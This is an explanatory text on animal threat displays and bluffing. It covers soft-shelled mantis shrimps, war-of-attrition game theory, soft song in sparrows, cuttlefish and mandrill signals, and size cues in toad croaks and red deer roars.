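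The proportion of soft residents may also vary over the month. In *Gonodactylus zacae*, from the Gulf of California, Reaka found that 65% of moults fell in the weeks beginning with a new or full moon. She suggested that moulting together protects the animals, because more of their potential attackers are soft at the same time. In another species, from Hawaii, she found no significant clustering. Where moults cluster, an intruder has more reason to doubt a threat during the weeks when many animals moult, but it is also more likely to be soft itself in those weeks.

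### Which opponents they threaten

Eldridge Adams and Caldwell published a more detailed study of *G. bredini* in 1990. They found that newly moulted residents were more likely to threaten smaller intruders and more likely to flee from larger ones.

The bluff often worked. Intruders were less likely to escalate against a soft resident that displayed, and the resident was more likely to keep its cavity. Residents that displayed also suffered fewer injuries than those that stayed put without threatening. Residents that fled avoided the fight but lost the cavity and its protection from predators.

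The display had a stronger effect on smaller intruders, which have more to fear from a hard-shelled resident because larger mantis shrimps strike harder and usually win. A much larger intruder might expect to win even if the resident could fight, so the threat gives it less reason to leave. Soft residents fled from large intruders and threatened small ones, so they used the display where it was most likely to succeed.

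This selectiveness also makes the display's effect harder to measure. If residents mostly threaten small intruders, those that display will keep more cavities partly because small intruders are easier to deter. A fair comparison has to match displaying and non-displaying residents by opponent size. Even then, residents that display may have moulted a day or two earlier than those that don't, and so have slightly harder exoskeletons. The stronger effect on smaller intruders is what one would expect if the display did deter them, but only an experiment that controlled which residents displayed could rule out the other explanations.

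Residents are well placed to be selective about bluffing because a mantis shrimp in its hole can see the whole body of an intruder in the open, while the intruder can see only part of the resident.

### Does a failed bluff make anyone more cautious?

Adams and Caldwell found no sign in second encounters that intruders or residents had learned from a failed bluff. Intruders that had evicted a bluffer were no more sceptical of the next threat, and residents whose bluff had failed did not bluff less the next time.

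These null results are weak evidence that mantis shrimps never learn to distrust threats. Such a test can use only animals from contests in which a bluff failed, and many bluffs succeed, so the usable sample is much smaller than the number of contests staged. With 20 animals in each of two groups, about the size of the groups in the 1983 experiment, a researcher would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 40% in the proportion of intruders deterred. Detecting it reliably, four times out of five, would take nearly 100 animals in each group. A small experiment can show that intruders do not stop believing threats altogether after one failed bluff, but it can easily miss a moderate increase in scepticism.

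*Learning in Stomatopod Crustaceans* reports that mantis shrimps learn to identify individual competitors by sight and smell, so the lack of an effect is not due to an inability to learn about opponents. In 1985 Caldwell tested this in a related species by making each intruder fight two residents, one slightly longer than itself, which kept its cavity, and one much shorter, which the intruder evicted. He then offered the intruder empty cavities containing water that smelled of one resident or the other. Intruders took a median of 19 seconds to enter when the water smelled of the resident they had evicted, and 324 seconds when it smelled of the one that had beaten them. They did not respond differently to the smells of large and small strangers, so they were not simply reacting to size.

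An animal that remembers its opponents may still gain little from remembering a bluff. The resident that bluffed will be dangerous again within about ten days, so an intruder that remembered it as weak would soon be wrong. It would also usually be a mistake to conclude that other residents' threats are empty, because most residents are hard-shelled at any given time.

Residents whose bluff has failed have little reason to change either. While they remain soft, they can only threaten, flee or wait to be hit, and a failed threat against one intruder does not make fleeing or waiting safer against another.

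Memory could even help the bluffer. Caldwell found that mantis shrimps give extra meral spreads in the days before they moult, while they can still fight. A neighbour that has learned to avoid a resident may keep avoiding it after the resident's shell has gone soft. This would work best where the same animals meet repeatedly, and Caldwell has seen up to 22 *N. bredini* living in one rock for several days. But the extra displays have other possible explanations. For instance, the changes that prepare the body for a moult might make the animal more defensive. A direct test would compare how neighbours and strangers treat the same newly moulted resident. If earlier displays protect it, neighbours should be slower than strangers to challenge it.

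### What an intruder can see and smell

An intruder that could detect a soft shell in some other way would not need to rely on the threat. Franklin and colleagues tested what intruders of another Caribbean species, *Neogonodactylus oerstedii*, learn from a resident's colour and smell. The meral spot of this species looks purple to people and reflects ultraviolet light, which mantis shrimps can see.

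They first measured the spots of 29 animals. Colour and brightness were only weakly related to body length, and not at all to how heavy an animal was for its length, so the spot alone is a poor guide to size. It might indicate how well an animal can strike, since *Differences in signal contrast and camouflage among different colour variations* cites evidence that animals with darker spots perform better with their striking limbs. The paper suggests that diet could link the two and make the colour an honest signal. But Franklin and colleagues think the spot's reflectance is probably fixed after each moult, in which case it cannot track the hardening of the limb from day to day.

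They then staged contests between pairs of the same sex and similar length. They covered some residents' meral spots with sunscreen and sealed it with a mixture of superglue and nail varnish, which cut the spots' ultraviolet reflection by about 85%. They also took away some intruders' sense of smell by dipping their antennae in fresh water. Thirty of the 40 pairs interacted, leaving six to nine pairs in each combination of treatments.

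Intruders made their first aggressive move sooner against residents with painted spots, and attacked or threatened at a higher rate. Because the experimenters decided which residents had painted spots, this is better evidence that the display restrains intruders than comparing residents that chose to display with those that did not. However, the paint also made the spots about 30% brighter in visible light, and the residents in the other group had no paint. Intruders may have been responding to either difference. The treatment did not detectably affect who won, though with so few contests only a large effect would have shown up.

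Franklin and colleagues interpret the ultraviolet reflection as an amplifier, which makes the display more conspicuous or draws attention to the striking limb. The colour is unlikely to signal resolve by itself, since it cannot change within minutes as resolve can. If the spot is an amplifier, it helps a soft resident in the same way as a hard one, by drawing attention to a weapon whose condition the intruder cannot see.

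Intruders that could not smell approached the cavity faster, perhaps because they did not know it was occupied, and were less aggressive once the contest began. Earlier work had shown that mantis shrimps use smell to judge an opponent's size and to recognise animals they have fought before. An intruder may therefore know how large the resident is without knowing whether its shell is hard. Odour does not reveal everything about an animal's condition. Male *N. bredini*, for example, can recognise a female by smell but apparently cannot tell whether she is ready to breed. Franklin and colleagues did not compare newly moulted residents with hard-shelled ones, so their results do not show whether a mantis shrimp can smell a recent moult. If it can, it is difficult to explain why the bluff works.

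### Exchanging blows on the tail plate

Mantis shrimps can also test each other by force. In telson sparring, one animal curls its armoured tail plate, the telson, in front of its body, and the other hits the telson with its clubs. The rivals strike each other repeatedly, often without serious injury. Franklin and colleagues cite research on *N. bredini* in which the animal that landed more blows was more likely to win.

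The tail plate makes this test much less dangerous than a blow to the rest of the body. Green (2024), in *Behavior and morphology combine to influence energy dissipation in mantis shrimp (Stomatopoda)*, describes earlier work in which tail plates fixed to a bench absorbed about 69% of the impact energy of a dropped steel ball. Green filmed 28 blows between live *N. bredini* at 30,000 or more frames a second and found that the tail plate absorbed about 20% more energy than in the bench tests, probably because a live animal holds its tail off the ground and its whole body gives way when the blow lands. How tightly the animal curled its tail made no detectable difference.

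Sparring is most common when rivals are evenly matched. In *N. bredini*, it made up 66% of all behaviour in contests between animals of the same length, compared with 38% in randomly matched pairs, according to *Mantis shrimp use ritualized sparring as an aggressive signal in escalated contests*. The defensive tail curl predicted when the loser would retreat. Mantis shrimps evidently take account of the opponent as well as themselves, whereas crickets seem simply to leave after taking a certain amount of punishment. Green cites a study in which mantis shrimps struck relatively small opponents more slowly, and with less energy, than relatively large ones.

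A soft resident should fail this test whether it strikes or is struck, because it cannot hit the intruder's tail plate without harming itself and its own tail plate offers little protection. Its bluff can therefore last only until the intruder is willing to strike, which fits Steger and Caldwell's observation that residents fled as soon as intruders called their bluff. If equal-sized rivals are the most likely to spar, a soft resident also has good reason to threaten intruders smaller than itself.

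Even a test on an armoured plate is risky, because the intruder has to come within reach of an animal that may have working clubs and is striking from a protected position. The display succeeds when the intruder leaves without taking that risk.

### A few days of weakness, or a lifetime

A newly moulted mantis shrimp has almost no chance of winning a fight, but it needs to keep rivals away for ten days at most. A male fiddler crab with a regrown claw can still win some fights, though his weapon may be weak for the rest of his life. The mantis shrimp also has more to lose if its bluff fails, because it is soft and may not survive the first blow, while a crab that gives up early will probably lose only his burrow.

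Rivals could also gain more from remembering a weakness that lasts longer. A crab that learned which of its neighbours had a weak claw could use that knowledge for months, whereas a mantis shrimp that learned a neighbour's clubs were soft would have to return within days, before they hardened.

The mantis shrimp's behaviour is also clearer evidence of bluffing as a tactic than the crab's. Soft residents display far more than hard ones, choose opponents that are easier to deter, and run when the threat fails. In this species, at least, an animal that threatens vigorously may be unwilling to fight at all. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons later built a mathematical model in which the strongest and weakest animals threaten but those of middling strength do not.

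## Do threat displays reveal how far an animal will go?

Soft-shelled and armoured mantis shrimps give the same threat display, so an intruder cannot tell from the display alone which of them will fight. Biologists in the 1970s doubted that threats could reliably reveal resolve in any species. A rival can often see how large an animal is, but not how long it is prepared to continue.

### The case for concealing resolve

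The argument grew out of a model that Maynard Smith analysed in *The theory of games and the evolution of animal conflicts* (1974). Two animals display at each other without touching, displaying takes time and energy from both, and the one that continues longer wins. Biologists call this the war of attrition.

Suppose two animals compete for a prize worth 10 points, and each loses 1 point for every minute of display. One is prepared to stay for four minutes and the other for six. After four minutes the first leaves, having lost 4 points, and the second takes the prize for a net gain of 6.

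If the first animal's display reveals its four-minute limit, its opponent can win by staying slightly longer, losing about 4 points to gain a prize worth 10. Even an opponent that had meant to give up after two minutes should now stay, so the honest animal loses almost every contest. If the first animal instead displays like one that will stay for 12 minutes, its opponent would have to lose 12 points to win 10, and does better to leave at once. The exaggerator then takes the whole prize, loses almost no points, and never reveals its real limit.

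The conclusion that such announcements should become worthless rests on four premises:

1. The animal prepared to continue longer wins.
2. An animal can change how long it stays after seeing its rival's display.
3. An animal with little resolve can give the strongest display as cheaply as one with a great deal.
4. Receivers go on responding to a display only while it helps them predict what the sender will do.

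If all four hold, animals that announce their real limits lose to opponents that stay slightly longer. Animals that exaggerate replace them, until every animal gives the strongest display whatever its resolve. Receivers then learn nothing from the display and stop responding to it. *Signaling Aggression* (Van Staaden, Searcy and Hanlon, 2011) traces this reasoning to the earliest game-theoretical work on threats, including Maynard Smith's.

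The contest then becomes a test of endurance between animals that conceal their limits. Maynard Smith concluded that persistence should vary widely, either between individuals or in the same individual from one contest to the next. A fixed limit would not be stable, because if every animal stayed for exactly ten minutes, one that stayed for eleven would always win. Suppose the prize is worth 10 points and an animal loses one point for each minute it waits. In the stable pattern, each animal has about a one-in-ten chance of leaving in any given minute, however long it has already stayed, so even a very long display would not mean that the sender was about to leave. An animal that waits another six seconds loses 0.1 points but gains a 1% chance of winning 10 points, which is also worth 0.1, so no limit does better than any other. About 39% of animals would give up within five minutes, while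 14% would be prepared to stay for more than twenty.

Animals still have an incentive to exaggerate when the prize is worth more to one rival than to the other. A hungry animal, for example, should wait longer for food than a well-fed one. But if a hungry animal's display made its rivals leave, well-fed animals would gain by copying it.

Later theorists mostly challenged the premise that the strongest display has the same drawbacks for every animal. In Magnus Enquist's 1985 model, for instance, a weak animal that bluffs risks an attack from a strong one. Before that, however, observations of birds seemed to support the prediction itself well.

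### Caryl's evidence and Hinde's reply

Before game theory reached biology, ethologists assumed that displays reveal an animal's motivation. Peter Caryl challenged this view in *Communication By Agonistic Displays* (1979). He extended the war of attrition model to contests that involve attack as well as display, assuming that attacking reduces an animal's fitness more than displaying does. He then compared the model's predictions with data on birds' threat displays.

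According to Hurd's summary, Caryl found that few threat displays, if any, led to an attack more than half the time, and that the likelihood of attack differed little between displays of the same species. A single display could predict giving up as well as it predicted attack. An opponent could apparently learn little from a display about what the sender would do next.

A display can be informative, though, even if an attack seldom follows it. Suppose an animal attacks in 5% of encounters when it has not displayed and in 30% when it has. An attack is still unlikely after a display, but it is six times as likely as without one, so a rival with little to gain might sensibly leave. Reviewers in the early 2000s concluded that threat displays predict escalation consistently but weakly. Hurd accepts this, but still calls the displays "quite ambiguous signals" at best.

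In 1981, the ethologist Robert Hinde replied to Caryl, arguing that animals use displays to negotiate and that what an animal does after displaying depends partly on how its opponent responds. A bird that threatens may be ready to attack if its rival stays but content to keep feeding if its rival leaves. In that case, observers will see few attacks after displays, because many of the displays will have made the rival leave.

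If birds make 100 threats and would attack any rival that stayed, but 80 rivals leave, an observer will record attacks after only 20% of the threats. The figure would be the same if only a fifth of the birds were prepared to attack, the rest were bluffing, and every rival stayed. It could be even lower if more of the birds were bluffing. An observer cannot distinguish these cases by counting attacks after displays without also knowing which rivals stayed.

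Hinde's reply therefore weakens Caryl's evidence but does not solve the theoretical problem. If rivals leave because a display usually means that the sender will attack those that stay, an animal with no intention of attacking would also gain by giving the display.

### What a test has to control

A sender that threatens but does not attack may have been bluffing, may have got what it wanted, or may have been ready to attack and then changed its mind. To distinguish bluffing from success, a researcher needs an opponent that behaves the same way whatever the sender does. If the opponent always stays, a display cannot make an attack unnecessary, so senders that display more strongly should attack more often if their displays are honest.

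A change of mind is harder to rule out. An animal's resolve may rise or fall during a contest, so a display can accurately show what the sender would do now without predicting well what it will do in five minutes. Researchers therefore need to record displays both at the start of the contest and shortly before the attack, and during a comparable period for animals that did not attack.

*Soft song is a reliable signal of aggressive intent in song sparrows* (Templeton, Akçay and colleagues, 2012) lists three criteria for a threat signal, taken from earlier work by Searcy and Beecher. Animals should give the signal more in disputes, it should predict that the sender will escalate, and receivers should respond to it differently than they do to a suitable alternative. The first criterion alone is weak, because an animal about to surrender may also display more during a dispute.

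Many older birdsong experiments could not test whether displays predict attack, because researchers played a recording of a rival on a male's territory and gave him nothing to attack. Akcay, Tom and colleagues showed in *Sing Softly And Carry A Big Stick* that seeing a rival can change how a male displays. They played male song sparrows recordings of their own songs, with or without a stuffed song sparrow in view. Only very quiet songs clearly increased when the males could see the stuffed bird. Wing-waving, in which a perched male fans one or both wings, may also have increased, but the difference was not statistically significant.

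### Song sparrows and a stuffed rival

In 2006 Searcy and two co-workers published the test that most later studies have copied, which van Staaden and colleagues describe in detail. The researchers briefly played song on a male song sparrow's territory and recorded his displays for five minutes. They then revealed a stuffed song sparrow above the loudspeaker, played more song, and gave the male 14 minutes to attack it. The stuffed bird could not retreat or fight back. Of the 95 males tested, 20 attacked.

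A male song sparrow typically has eight to twelve song types, which differ in nearly every note. He repeats one type several times, with small variations, before moving to another. The researchers compared attackers and non-attackers on six measures:

- how often the male switched between song types
- how often he switched between variations of the same type
- how often he replied with the song type he had just heard
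- his total number of songs
- his number of soft songs, sung far more quietly than normal
- his bouts of wing-waving

In the first five minutes, none of the six measures reliably distinguished males that would later attack from those that would not, though soft song came close. In the last minute before an attack, attackers gave clearly more soft songs than non-attackers did in a matching minute, but the other five measures still did not differ. Classifying males by their number of soft songs in that minute was correct for 74% of them.

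That figure needs context because most males did not attack. An observer who predicted that no male would attack would have been right about 75 of 95 males, or 79%. The same comparison is useful for two later experiments with a similar design, one on swamp sparrows by Ballentine, Searcy and Nowicki (2008), in *Reliable aggressive signalling in swamp sparrows*, and one on black-throated blue warblers by Hof and Hazlett (2010). Van Staaden and colleagues give the results of both.

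| Species | Males that attacked | Best predictors | Classified correctly from displays | Correct if no attack is predicted for any male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song sparrow | 20 of 95 | Soft song | 74% | 79% |
| Swamp sparrow | 9 of 40 | Soft song and wing-waving | 85% | 78% |
| Black-throated blue warbler | 19 of 54 | Soft song | 93% | 65% |

Always predicting no attack would be a poor rule for a rival, because it would miss every attack. Suppose the 74% accuracy in song sparrows applied equally to attackers and non-attackers. A rival using soft song to predict attacks would then class about 35 of the 95 males as dangerous, and 15 of those (43%) would attack. It would class the other 60 as safe, and five of those (8%) would attack. On this assumption, a male that sang many soft songs would be about five times as likely to attack as one that sang few, but still slightly more likely not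 to attack than to attack.

The warblers gave the strongest result, but the 93% comes from displays over the whole trial, so it is less of a forecast than a figure based only on displays before the stuffed bird appeared. In both the warblers and the swamp sparrows, soft song during that earlier period was also more common among males that later attacked, so soft song is probably not just the first movement of an attack already under way.

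It is less clear how much a rival learns from soft song that it could not learn by watching. In the 2006 experiment, a male's distance from the loudspeaker in both the first five minutes and the last minute also predicted whether he would attack. Males sing softly mainly at close range. In the experiment by Templeton and colleagues, the share of time a male spent within half a metre of the stuffed bird correctly classified 14 of 18 males as attackers or non-attackers. A rival can see an opponent coming closer, so soft song may partly duplicate information it already has.

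A stuffed bird also cannot hurt its attacker, so some males that attacked it might have held back from a live rival. The experiments show that soft song predicts attack when attack is safe. That is a good reason to think soft song reflects willingness to fight, but the experiments do not measure how much risk a singing male would accept.

### Why the other displays did not predict attack

Five of the six song sparrow displays fit Caryl's picture of uninformative threats. Van Staaden and colleagues mention one explanation, Andersson's, that such displays once predicted attack but lost their value as bluffing spread. If the 1970s argument is right about how this happens, nearly all males should now give the displays at the same maximal level. But males still differed in how they used the displays, and these differences had little to do with who attacked.

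Another explanation is that some displays threaten something less than an attack. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* (Beecher 2021) describes how neighbouring song sparrows in western North America negotiate boundaries. Young males there learn songs from the birds around them, so neighbours usually share some song types.

Suppose two males share songs A, B and C. The first finds a good nest site just across the boundary, moves towards it and sings B. His neighbour can reply with B, which is a low-level threat, or with A or C, which acknowledges the first male without escalating. He can also sing a song they do not share, which lowers the tension while showing that he is at home. If the neighbour replies with B, the first male can keep singing B and escalate further, switch to another song, or fall silent. Soft song and wing-waving come shortly before a fight.

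On this account, matching a rival's song should predict the next step in the dispute but need not predict attack well, because the rivals have several chances to settle before then. Black-throated blue warblers show a similar pattern. Males that used a particular song type early in a simulated intrusion sang more softly later, and males that sang softly were more likely to attack, but the early song type did not itself predict attack.

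Researchers sometimes infer that a display is a threat from how strongly birds respond while it is in use. In yellow-breasted boubous, an African species whose pairs sing duets, *Song type and song type matching are important for joint territorial defense* reports that matching an intruder's song signalled a stronger threat. This is evidence that matching accompanies a stronger defence, but a separate test would be needed to show whether pairs that match are more likely to attack.

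This kind of negotiation is close to what Hinde proposed. Beecher argues that it can be partly honest because both neighbours would rather avoid a fight. Established neighbours also have to live beside each other after the dispute, unlike the anonymous rivals in the war of attrition.

### Why sing softly before an attack?

Soft songs can be 36 decibels quieter than a male's loudest songs, and other birds generally hear them only within about 10 to 20 metres. Animals usually make threats more impressive by making them larger or louder, yet a male sings softly when he is most dangerous. Beecher thinks this exception is only apparent, because normal song has to travel across a territory, whereas a male singing softly is already beside his opponent. Soft song also often includes very high notes that normal song lacks, so the two differ in more than volume.

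One explanation is that a male sings softly to keep other birds from overhearing, since they might trespass if they knew he was busy with an intruder. Searcy and Nowicki (2006), in *Signal interception and the use of soft song in aggressive interactions*, tested this by simulating contests between an owner and an intruder. According to van Staaden and colleagues, other males intruded more when the simulated owner sang softly than when he sang loudly, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. They suggest instead that singing softly makes it clear which bird is being threatened, because only that bird can hear the song.

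The extra intrusions suggest that singing softly puts a male at a disadvantage, because he temporarily stops using his song for other purposes. Searcy, Anderson and Nowicki (2008), in *Is bird song a reliable signal of aggressive intent?*, propose this as the disadvantage of soft song and doubt that singing softly makes the male more vulnerable to attack. But a bluffing male would also have to interrupt his normal singing, so it is not obvious that this would deter him more than a male who meant to attack.

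Soft song predicts attack in birds other than those in the table. Baker (2012) lists the corncrake, which is not a songbird, alongside the two sparrows and the warbler. In *Quiet violence*, Moran, Doucet and colleagues (2018) simulated intruders with recordings and model birds, and identified soft song as an aggressive signal in Savannah sparrows. The review *Quiet threats* concludes that quiet vocal signals are the best predictors of attack in many birds, but that most explanations of why they remain reliable still lack a critical test.

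### Do rivals respond to soft song?

A threat benefits an animal only if it affects the opponent. Anderson, Nowicki and Searcy (2007), in *Soft song in song sparrows*, found no evidence that males responded more aggressively to soft song than to loud song. Templeton and colleagues suspected that the experiment could not have revealed a difference, because the recordings were played inside the male's territory, where any intruder is a serious threat, and there was no stuffed bird for him to attack.

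Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison with 18 male song sparrows in a Seattle park, this time using a stuffed bird posed as an aggressive intruder. They lured each male with loud song and, once he came within four metres, either continued with loud song or switched to soft song at a tenth of the amplitude. Each male experienced both treatments, at least two days apart.

When the intruder switched to soft song, males spent more time within half a metre of it, waved their wings more and sang a larger share of their own songs softly. Four males attacked in both trials, ten in neither, four only when they heard soft song and none only when they heard loud song. The difference in attacks is suggestive but weak, since if the treatment made no difference, all four males that attacked in just one trial would do so in the same treatment one time in eight.

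The treatments differed in more than volume. The loud recordings used the male's own songs, while the soft ones also included warbled songs from other birds. Males may have been reacting partly to an unfamiliar voice or to the warbling. Wild males do mix warbled songs into their soft singing, so the comparison was realistic, but it does not isolate the effect of loudness.

The males' more aggressive response also doesn't show that soft song intimidated them. They were defending their own territories, so they had good reason to stay. To find out whether soft song drives rivals away, researchers would need to test it on birds with less to lose, such as intruders. Van Staaden and colleagues cite work on corncrakes in which soft calls seemed to make some receivers retreat, but they know of no such demonstration for soft song.

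### Males that threaten too little

Some song sparrows signal more honestly than others. Akçay, Campbell and Beecher (2014), in *Individual differences affect honest signalling in a songbird*, asked whether lasting differences between males explain why their signals predict aggression imperfectly. Olena, in *Behavior Brief*, reports that individual males were consistent over time in how honestly they signalled.

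Akçay and colleagues (2015), in *The fitness consequences of honesty*, say that most departures from honest signalling in this species are by aggressive males that sing few soft songs, rather than by bluffers. These males approach an intruder closely and repeatedly but give less warning than this behaviour would suggest. The argument from the 1970s predicts the opposite, that unaggressive males will exaggerate until all males display at the maximum.

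Akçay and colleagues then compared how long different males survived on their territories. Aggressive males survived longer if they sang few soft songs, while unaggressive males survived longer if they sang many. Both kinds of misleading male therefore seemed to do better than males whose songs matched their behaviour, which makes it harder to explain why soft song predicts attack. However, survival is only part of reproductive success, and because the researchers did not manipulate how much males signalled, something else about the misleading males may have kept them alive.

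### Changing resolve without changing the body

Another way to test whether a display reflects resolve is to change an animal's motivation and see whether its display changes too. Cuttlefish are a good example because they can change their skin patterns in less than a second. When a male European cuttlefish confronts another male, he shows high-contrast stripes and extends a large arm towards his rival. The darkness of his face varies more than the rest of the display.

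Van Staaden and colleagues describe experiments in which Adamo and Hanlon measured facial darkness in contests between males. When one male withdrew before the contest escalated, he always had the lighter face. When both kept dark faces, they usually pushed each other and sometimes went on to grapple and bite. Adamo and Hanlon then let males that had lost copulate with a female before meeting the same opponent again. The losers' faces became much darker, and they no longer withdrew.

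A brief mating would not have made a male much stronger, so the darker face probably reflected greater resolve. The males faced the same opponent that had just beaten them, so they were not just responding to a weaker one. But the live opponents could also change their behaviour, so the experiment does not isolate the sender as cleanly as one using a stuffed bird.

It is puzzling that a male cuttlefish unwilling to fight displays at all, let alone with a pale face. Adamo and Hanlon suggest that he needs the stripes and extended arm to show that he is male, since cuttlefish are poor at telling the sexes apart, and that the pale face shows he will not escalate. But a reluctant male could apparently darken his face and, if challenged, withdraw with little penalty, so it is unclear what prevents widespread bluffing.

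With hermit crabs, researchers can change the value of the prize instead. The crabs live in empty snail shells and fight each other for better ones. In *Fighting for shells*, Arnott and Elwood (2007) made some shells much less comfortable by gluing sand inside, so that the two rivals knew different things about a shell's quality. They found that this private information changed both the crabs' displays before a fight and how they then fought. The sand changed what a crab stood to gain or lose but not its size or claws, so displays before a fight depend on more than fighting ability.

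### Mandrills that know each other

Resolve is easier to judge when rivals have met before. Laidre (2005), in *Honest signaling of intentions*, analysed behaviour sequences that included threats in mandrills, large African monkeys that live in stable groups. He judged rank by which of two animals avoided the other when one approached. Other mandrills generally ignored threats from subordinates. In less than half of cases, subordinates responded as the dominant presumably wanted.

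The dominant was significantly more likely to direct further aggression at a subordinate that failed to give way than at one that did. Hinde described this pattern, in which the sender's next act depends on the response. Counting only how often a threat led to aggression would have missed this difference.

High rank alone does not explain the result, because the comparison is between different responses to dominants' threats. But Laidre was observing natural interactions, in which the subordinates chose how to respond. The result also does not show whether a dominant is more resolved when it threatens than when it does not. Its rivals may know from experience that it tends to persist, and take the threat as a sign of what it wants on this occasion.

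Laidre also found that riskier threats were more effective, and that mandrills were less likely to use the riskiest ones against higher-ranking opponents. But receivers almost never retaliated against a threat. He concluded that remembering individuals mattered more than the danger of displaying, at least among animals that already knew each other. In the war of attrition model, by contrast, an exaggerator always meets opponents that don't know how it behaved before.

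### Displays that do not match the body

The studies so far mostly compare a display with what the sender does next. Van Staaden and colleagues describe a method proposed by Hughes that instead compares the display with the sender's body. The researcher measures a signal, such as claw size, in many animals and works out what size to expect for each level of fighting ability. If an animal's ability predicts a 10 mm claw, a 12 mm claw exaggerates that ability by 2 mm and an 8 mm claw understates it by 2 mm.

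If exaggeration helps in contests, animals with larger claws than expected should show them more often. Arnott and Elwood later studied this prediction in hermit crabs. Van Staaden and colleagues cite their work and two studies by other researchers as evidence that dishonest signalling depends on the situation as well as on how far the signal departs from its expected size. An animal that exaggerates in one contest will not necessarily do so in the next.

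A large-clawed animal that displays often is not necessarily bluffing. Researchers who judge fighting ability by body size may underestimate an animal whose claw is large for its body, and it may display readily because it expects to win. But the claw may instead be weak, like a fiddler crab's regrown claw. Researchers have to measure how hard the claw can pinch to tell these cases apart.

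## Which displays are hard to fake?

Large animals tend to have large throats, which make different sounds from small ones. A call can therefore reveal body size even when the caller would gain by sounding bigger. Biologists call this an index signal, meaning that a physical constraint ties it to the quality it reveals. A rival can use it at a distance, without the risk that mantis shrimps take when they test each other's strength by exchanging blows. The best-known examples are the croaks of toads and the roars of red deer.

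### Deep croaks

A male common toad climbs onto a female's back and holds on until she spawns, while other males try to push him off. He croaks when they touch him, and larger males have deeper croaks. In *Deep croaks and fighting assessment in toads*, Davies and Halliday (1978) tested the effect of the croak separately from that of body size. They silenced the male on the female's back with a rubber band through his mouth, then played a recorded croak whenever a medium-sized rival touched the pair. Rivals attacked less when the recording was deep than when it was high-pitched. They also attacked large silenced males less than small ones with either recording, so the croak was not their only evidence of size.

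The experimenters in effect made a small toad bluff by pairing him with a deep recording, and the bluff helped him. The result shows that toads pay attention to pitch and would benefit from a deeper voice, but not whether a small toad could produce one.

### What a roar reveals

A red deer stag in poor condition probably cannot keep up a high rate of roaring, because roaring is tiring. Stags hold groups of females in the autumn rut and roar at challengers. Clutton-Brock and Albon (1979), in *The roaring of red deer and the evolution of honest advertisement*, described contests in which two stags roar back and forth at an increasing rate. Many challengers then leave. Others walk up and down beside the defending stag, and some of these encounters end with locked antlers. Stags that roared faster tended to be better fighters, and stags roared faster in response to recordings of fast roaring.

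The sound of each roar also carries information about size, because of how the throat produces it. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate, and the rate of vibration sets the pitch. The sound then passes through the throat and mouth, known as the vocal tract, where the air resonates and strengthens some frequencies more than others. These resonances are called formants. A longer tube has lower and more closely spaced resonances, and for a simple tube closed at one end the spacing is:

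spacing between resonances = speed of sound ÷ (2 × length of the tube)

If sound travels at 350 metres a second, the resonances of a 50 cm vocal tract are 350 Hz apart, and those of a 70 cm tract are 250 Hz apart. Pitch and resonances are largely independent, so a person can sing different vowels on the same note.

According to *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations*, vocal tract resonances are among the most reliable acoustic predictors of size in mammals because the tract grows in proportion to the rest of the body. Pitch is often a poor predictor. In adult red deer stags, neither vocal fold length nor roar pitch is related to body size. Elk, close relatives of red deer, give a whistling bugle at around 1,000 Hz, and *A Cervid Vocal Fold Model Suggests Greater Glottal Efficiency* concludes that such a high pitch is unlikely to advertise a large body.

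In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intrasexual agonistic interactions* (2005), Reby, McComb and colleagues tested whether stags use the resonances of a roar to assess rivals. They altered recorded roars so that the resonances matched callers of different sizes, and played them to stags. When the caller sounded larger, stags paid more attention, roared more in reply, and stretched their own vocal tracts further when roaring.

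Changing the pitch had no such effect. Garcia, Charlton and colleagues (2013), in *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency*, played roars to eight stags with harems in Richmond Park, London. Each stag heard the same roars at four pitches between 70 and 160 Hz, with everything else unchanged. The stags looked towards the loudspeaker in all 32 trials, roared back in 30 and approached in 16, but pitch made no reliable difference to any of these responses. An experiment with eight animals could have missed a small effect, but stags evidently do not respond to pitch as they do to resonances.

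Rivals do not necessarily respond to a display just because it is physically linked to size. Garcia and colleagues cite work on bullfrogs showing that larger males fight better and have deeper calls, but that males respond the same way to deep and high calls. To show that an index works as a threat, researchers need evidence that rivals respond to it, as well as anatomical evidence linking it to size.

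### Sounding bigger

Red deer stags exaggerate their size when they roar. A stag's larynx sits low in his neck at rest, and when he roars he pulls it down to his breastbone, which lengthens his vocal tract and lowers its resonances. *The descended larynx is not uniquely human* proposes that the low larynx evolved because it lets callers sound larger than they are.

If every stag exaggerates in proportion to his size, his rivals can still rank him correctly. Suppose three stags each lengthen their vocal tracts by 40%:

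| Stag | Tract at rest | Spacing at rest | Tract extended | Spacing when extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 cm | 350 Hz | 70 cm | 250 Hz |
| Medium | 55 cm | 318 Hz | 77 cm | 227 Hz |
| Large | 60 cm | 292 Hz | 84 cm | 208 Hz |

A listener whose responses evolved among roaring stags would treat 250 Hz as the sound of a small stag, although a listener that took 250 Hz to mean a 70 cm resting tract would greatly overestimate his size. The small stag is not bluffing as the term is used here, because his roar is what a stag of his size usually produces. The large stag has to keep exaggerating too, because at his resting length of 60 cm he would sound smaller than the small stag does at 70 cm.

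Roars can misrepresent which stag is larger if small stags exaggerate more than large ones. Suppose a small stag's vocal tract is 50 cm long at rest and a large stag's is 60 cm. If the small stag stretched his by 60% and the large one by only 30%, they would reach 80 cm and 78 cm, and the small stag would sound larger. The size difference would also be harder to hear if every stag added the same length instead of the same percentage. With an extra 20 cm each, the large stag's tract would be 14% longer than the small stag's, down from 20% at rest.

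A red deer stag sounds larger when he lowers his larynx to roar, but the larynx can go no lower than the breastbone. Bigger stags have longer necks, so the exaggeration seems to stay roughly proportional to body size. Reby and McComb, in *Anatomical constraints generate honesty*, analysed roars for cues to age and weight, and *Roaring High and Low* reports that the resonance spacing at full extension is still an honest indicator of body size in Scottish red deer. A stag often reaches full extension only towards the middle of a roar, although *Static and dynamic formant scaling conveys body size and aggression* describes how he pulls the larynx down before starting the most intense "harsh" roars. Listeners therefore learn most from a roar's lowest resonances, since a stag who stops short of full extension sounds smaller than he is.

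Large male green frogs normally have deeper calls than small ones. Bee, Perrill and Owen (2000), in *Male green frogs lower the pitch of acoustic signals in defense of territories*, found that males deepened their calls in response to a simulated rival, and raised the possibility that this change is a dishonest signal of size. Whether the deeper calls mislead rivals depends on whether small males lower their pitch more than large males do.

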